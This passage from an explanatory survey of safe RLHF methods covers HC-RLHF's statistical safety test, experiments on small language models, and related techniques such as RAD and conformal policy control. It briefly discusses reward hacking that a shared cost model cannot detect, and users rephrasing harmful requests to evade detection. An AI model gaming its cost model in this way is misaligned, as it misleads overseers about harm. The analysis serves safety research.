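Candidate B's average is below the limit, but it fails because five replies are too few to rule out a true average above the limit. With 4,000 replies and the same mean and standard deviation, its bound would be −0.7 and it would pass, even though one reply in five would still have a cost of 7.

(The printed algorithm compares the bound with zero whatever the limit is. For any limit other than zero, the user has to subtract the limit from each cost first.)

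The t-test assumes that the average of the sampled costs is normally distributed, which is only approximately true even for large samples. This makes the method "semi-safe", like the bootstrap bounds described earlier. Thomas and colleagues used the t-test in 2015 to calculate lower bounds on returns that were occasionally very high, and it tended to be too cautious. When costs are occasionally very high, an upper bound on cost tends not to be cautious enough. Suppose one reply in 10,000 has a cost of 30,000 and all others have a cost of −1. The true average is 2, but a sample of 4,000 replies has a 67% chance of including no costly one, in which case the candidate passes.

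Chittepu and colleagues also give a version for bounded costs that uses Hoeffding's inequality and avoids this assumption. If costs lie between −10 and 10, a candidate with an average cost of −2 needs at least 116 replies to pass.

The failure probability covers the whole procedure, including runs that return no model. If training always produced unsafe candidates, the test would reject at least 90% of them, but every model that passed would be unsafe. As with other bounds, the guarantee no longer holds if a user retrains after a rejection and reuses the same held-out prompts.

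### Thirty trials without a rejection

Chittepu and colleagues trained three small language models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. They first fine-tuned each on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. The comparisons came from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. The baselines were the fine-tuned model and Safe RLHF, which used the same reward and cost models as HC-RLHF.

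The HC-RLHF paper measures the failure rate by running the algorithm 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, each time with 1,000 resampled training examples, a limit of 0 and δ = 10%. It then checks each result on a large separate dataset, and no run returned an unsafe model. No run returned "No Solution Found" either, because every candidate passed the safety test.

No failures in 30 independent trials would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the promised 10%. These trials resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. They also provide little evidence that the test itself works, since it never had to reject anything. The strict training limit alone may explain why there were no failures.

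In a second experiment, on Llama3.2-3B, Chittepu and colleagues tested five successively lower limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12), using 72,000 examples for training and 4,000 for the safety test. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed the two lowest. They ran each setting only once, which they note is too little to estimate a failure rate.

They also had another language model, GPT-4o mini, compare replies to 100 unseen prompts.

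| Model | Criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

HC-RLHF was clearly more helpful on both models, but its lead in harmlessness is less certain. A sign test that ignores ties gives p-values of about 0.06 and 0.10, so the lead could be due to chance.

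### Why one reply needs no simulator

As the section on BROIL explained, a language model's next state is the text so far plus one token. HC-RLHF instead treats the whole reply as a single action, so no later state matters. The candidate model generates the test replies itself, so the test doesn't need importance weights. These replies are new rollouts, so HC-RLHF is not fully offline in that sense, but they harm nobody because no user sees them.

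The prompts are the part of the environment that the user can't generate this way. The guarantee assumes that prompts after deployment come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Suppose 5% of test prompts are attempts to get harmful answers, with an average cost of 10, and the rest have an average cost of −2, so the overall average is −1.4. If such attempts rise to 20% of prompts, the average becomes 0.4 and the model exceeds a limit of 0, even though it responds to each prompt as before. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection, and leave shifts of this kind to future work.

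As with robots, nobody knows the transition probabilities in a conversation, where the user's next message depends on the model's reply. A reply that looks harmless alone may encourage someone to continue with a dangerous plan, and HC-RLHF doesn't model this. In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri and Jain (2025) study preference learning, partly motivated by multi-turn conversations. Their method keeps a posterior over both the dynamics and the reward, and combines logged preferences with online exploration, which they consider essential.

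### Harm that the cost model misses

The bound applies to the average output of the learned cost model. If that model underestimates true harm by 1 on average, candidate A's bound of −0.7 should be 0.3, and testing more replies would not reveal the error. The safety test uses new prompts but the same cost model as training, so it can't detect reward hacking. HC-RLHF also uses a single cost model and has no equivalent of the reward posterior in Bayesian REX.

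Another difficulty is that, as with Bayesian REX, the comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the costs. Safe RLHF adds training terms that raise the costs of harmful replies and lower those of harmless ones. HC-RLHF omits these terms, so its training doesn't tie a cost of zero to the boundary between harmful and harmless.

A later experiment shows that a cost limit of zero can be easy to meet. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) also trained their cost model with the plain Bradley-Terry likelihood. Before any safety training, their fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B had an average cost of about 0, and the cost model classed only 55% of its replies as safe. A model only slightly less harmful than this one could therefore pass a test with a limit of 0.

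People could judge the held-out replies instead. If they judged none of 300 independent replies harmful, we would have 95% confidence that they would judge fewer than 1% of all replies harmful, as in the held-out test for cloning. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses human judgements of harmlessness in every round of training, but it also starts new trajectories from every state and every state-action pair, which would require a simulator in robotics.

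*High-Confidence Policy Improvement from Human Feedback* (Tse, Thomas and Niekum, 2025) presents a related algorithm, POSTPI, which starts from a set of preferences and an initial policy chosen by the user. It limits the probability of returning a policy that is worse than the initial one under the true reward, which nobody observes. POSTPI reliably kept to this limit on simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium.

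### Beyond the average and beyond pass or fail

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison of whole cost distributions. Its method, RAD, lines up the costs of the trained model and the starting model by quantile and adds up the improvements:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\;Q_{\text{start}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, w(q) is the weight on that quantile, and κ is the required improvement, which was 10 in the experiments. With equal weights, the constraint can hold even when the tail gets worse. If the starting model's cost is always 0 and the new model's cost is −12 on 90% of replies and 50 on the rest, the improvement is 10.8 and the constraint holds. If all the weight is on the worst 10%, as in CVaR, the improvement is 0 and the constraint fails.

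The cost model classed 97% of the CVaR version's replies as safe, compared with 93% of Safe RLHF's, but the CVaR version's replies were less helpful. On HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, GPT-4o mini chose the CVaR version's reply in 28.6% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 24.9%, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. RAD changes the training objective and doesn't add a held-out test like HC-RLHF's. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) uses chance constraints in fine-tuning, which limit the probability of a violation instead of the average cost.

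Other 2026 methods act when the model is in use. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost as it generates text. Pass-or-fail tests discard even a candidate that fails narrowly. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by limiting how many times more likely any action can be than under a known safe policy. If the safe policy gives an answer 2% of the time and the new policy gives it 10% of the time, a cap of 3 means the combined policy gives it about 6% of the time, before rescaling. Data from the safe policy determine how high the cap can be.

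This approach needs recorded losses from the safe policy but no trial runs of the new one. Unlike HC-RLHF, it guarantees only that the expected loss stays within the user's tolerance on average over possible calibration datasets, so a particular dataset can still lead to a policy that exceeds that tolerance. In a biomolecular design task, moderate risk control even improved the results, because the policy wasted fewer evaluations on designs that could not be made.
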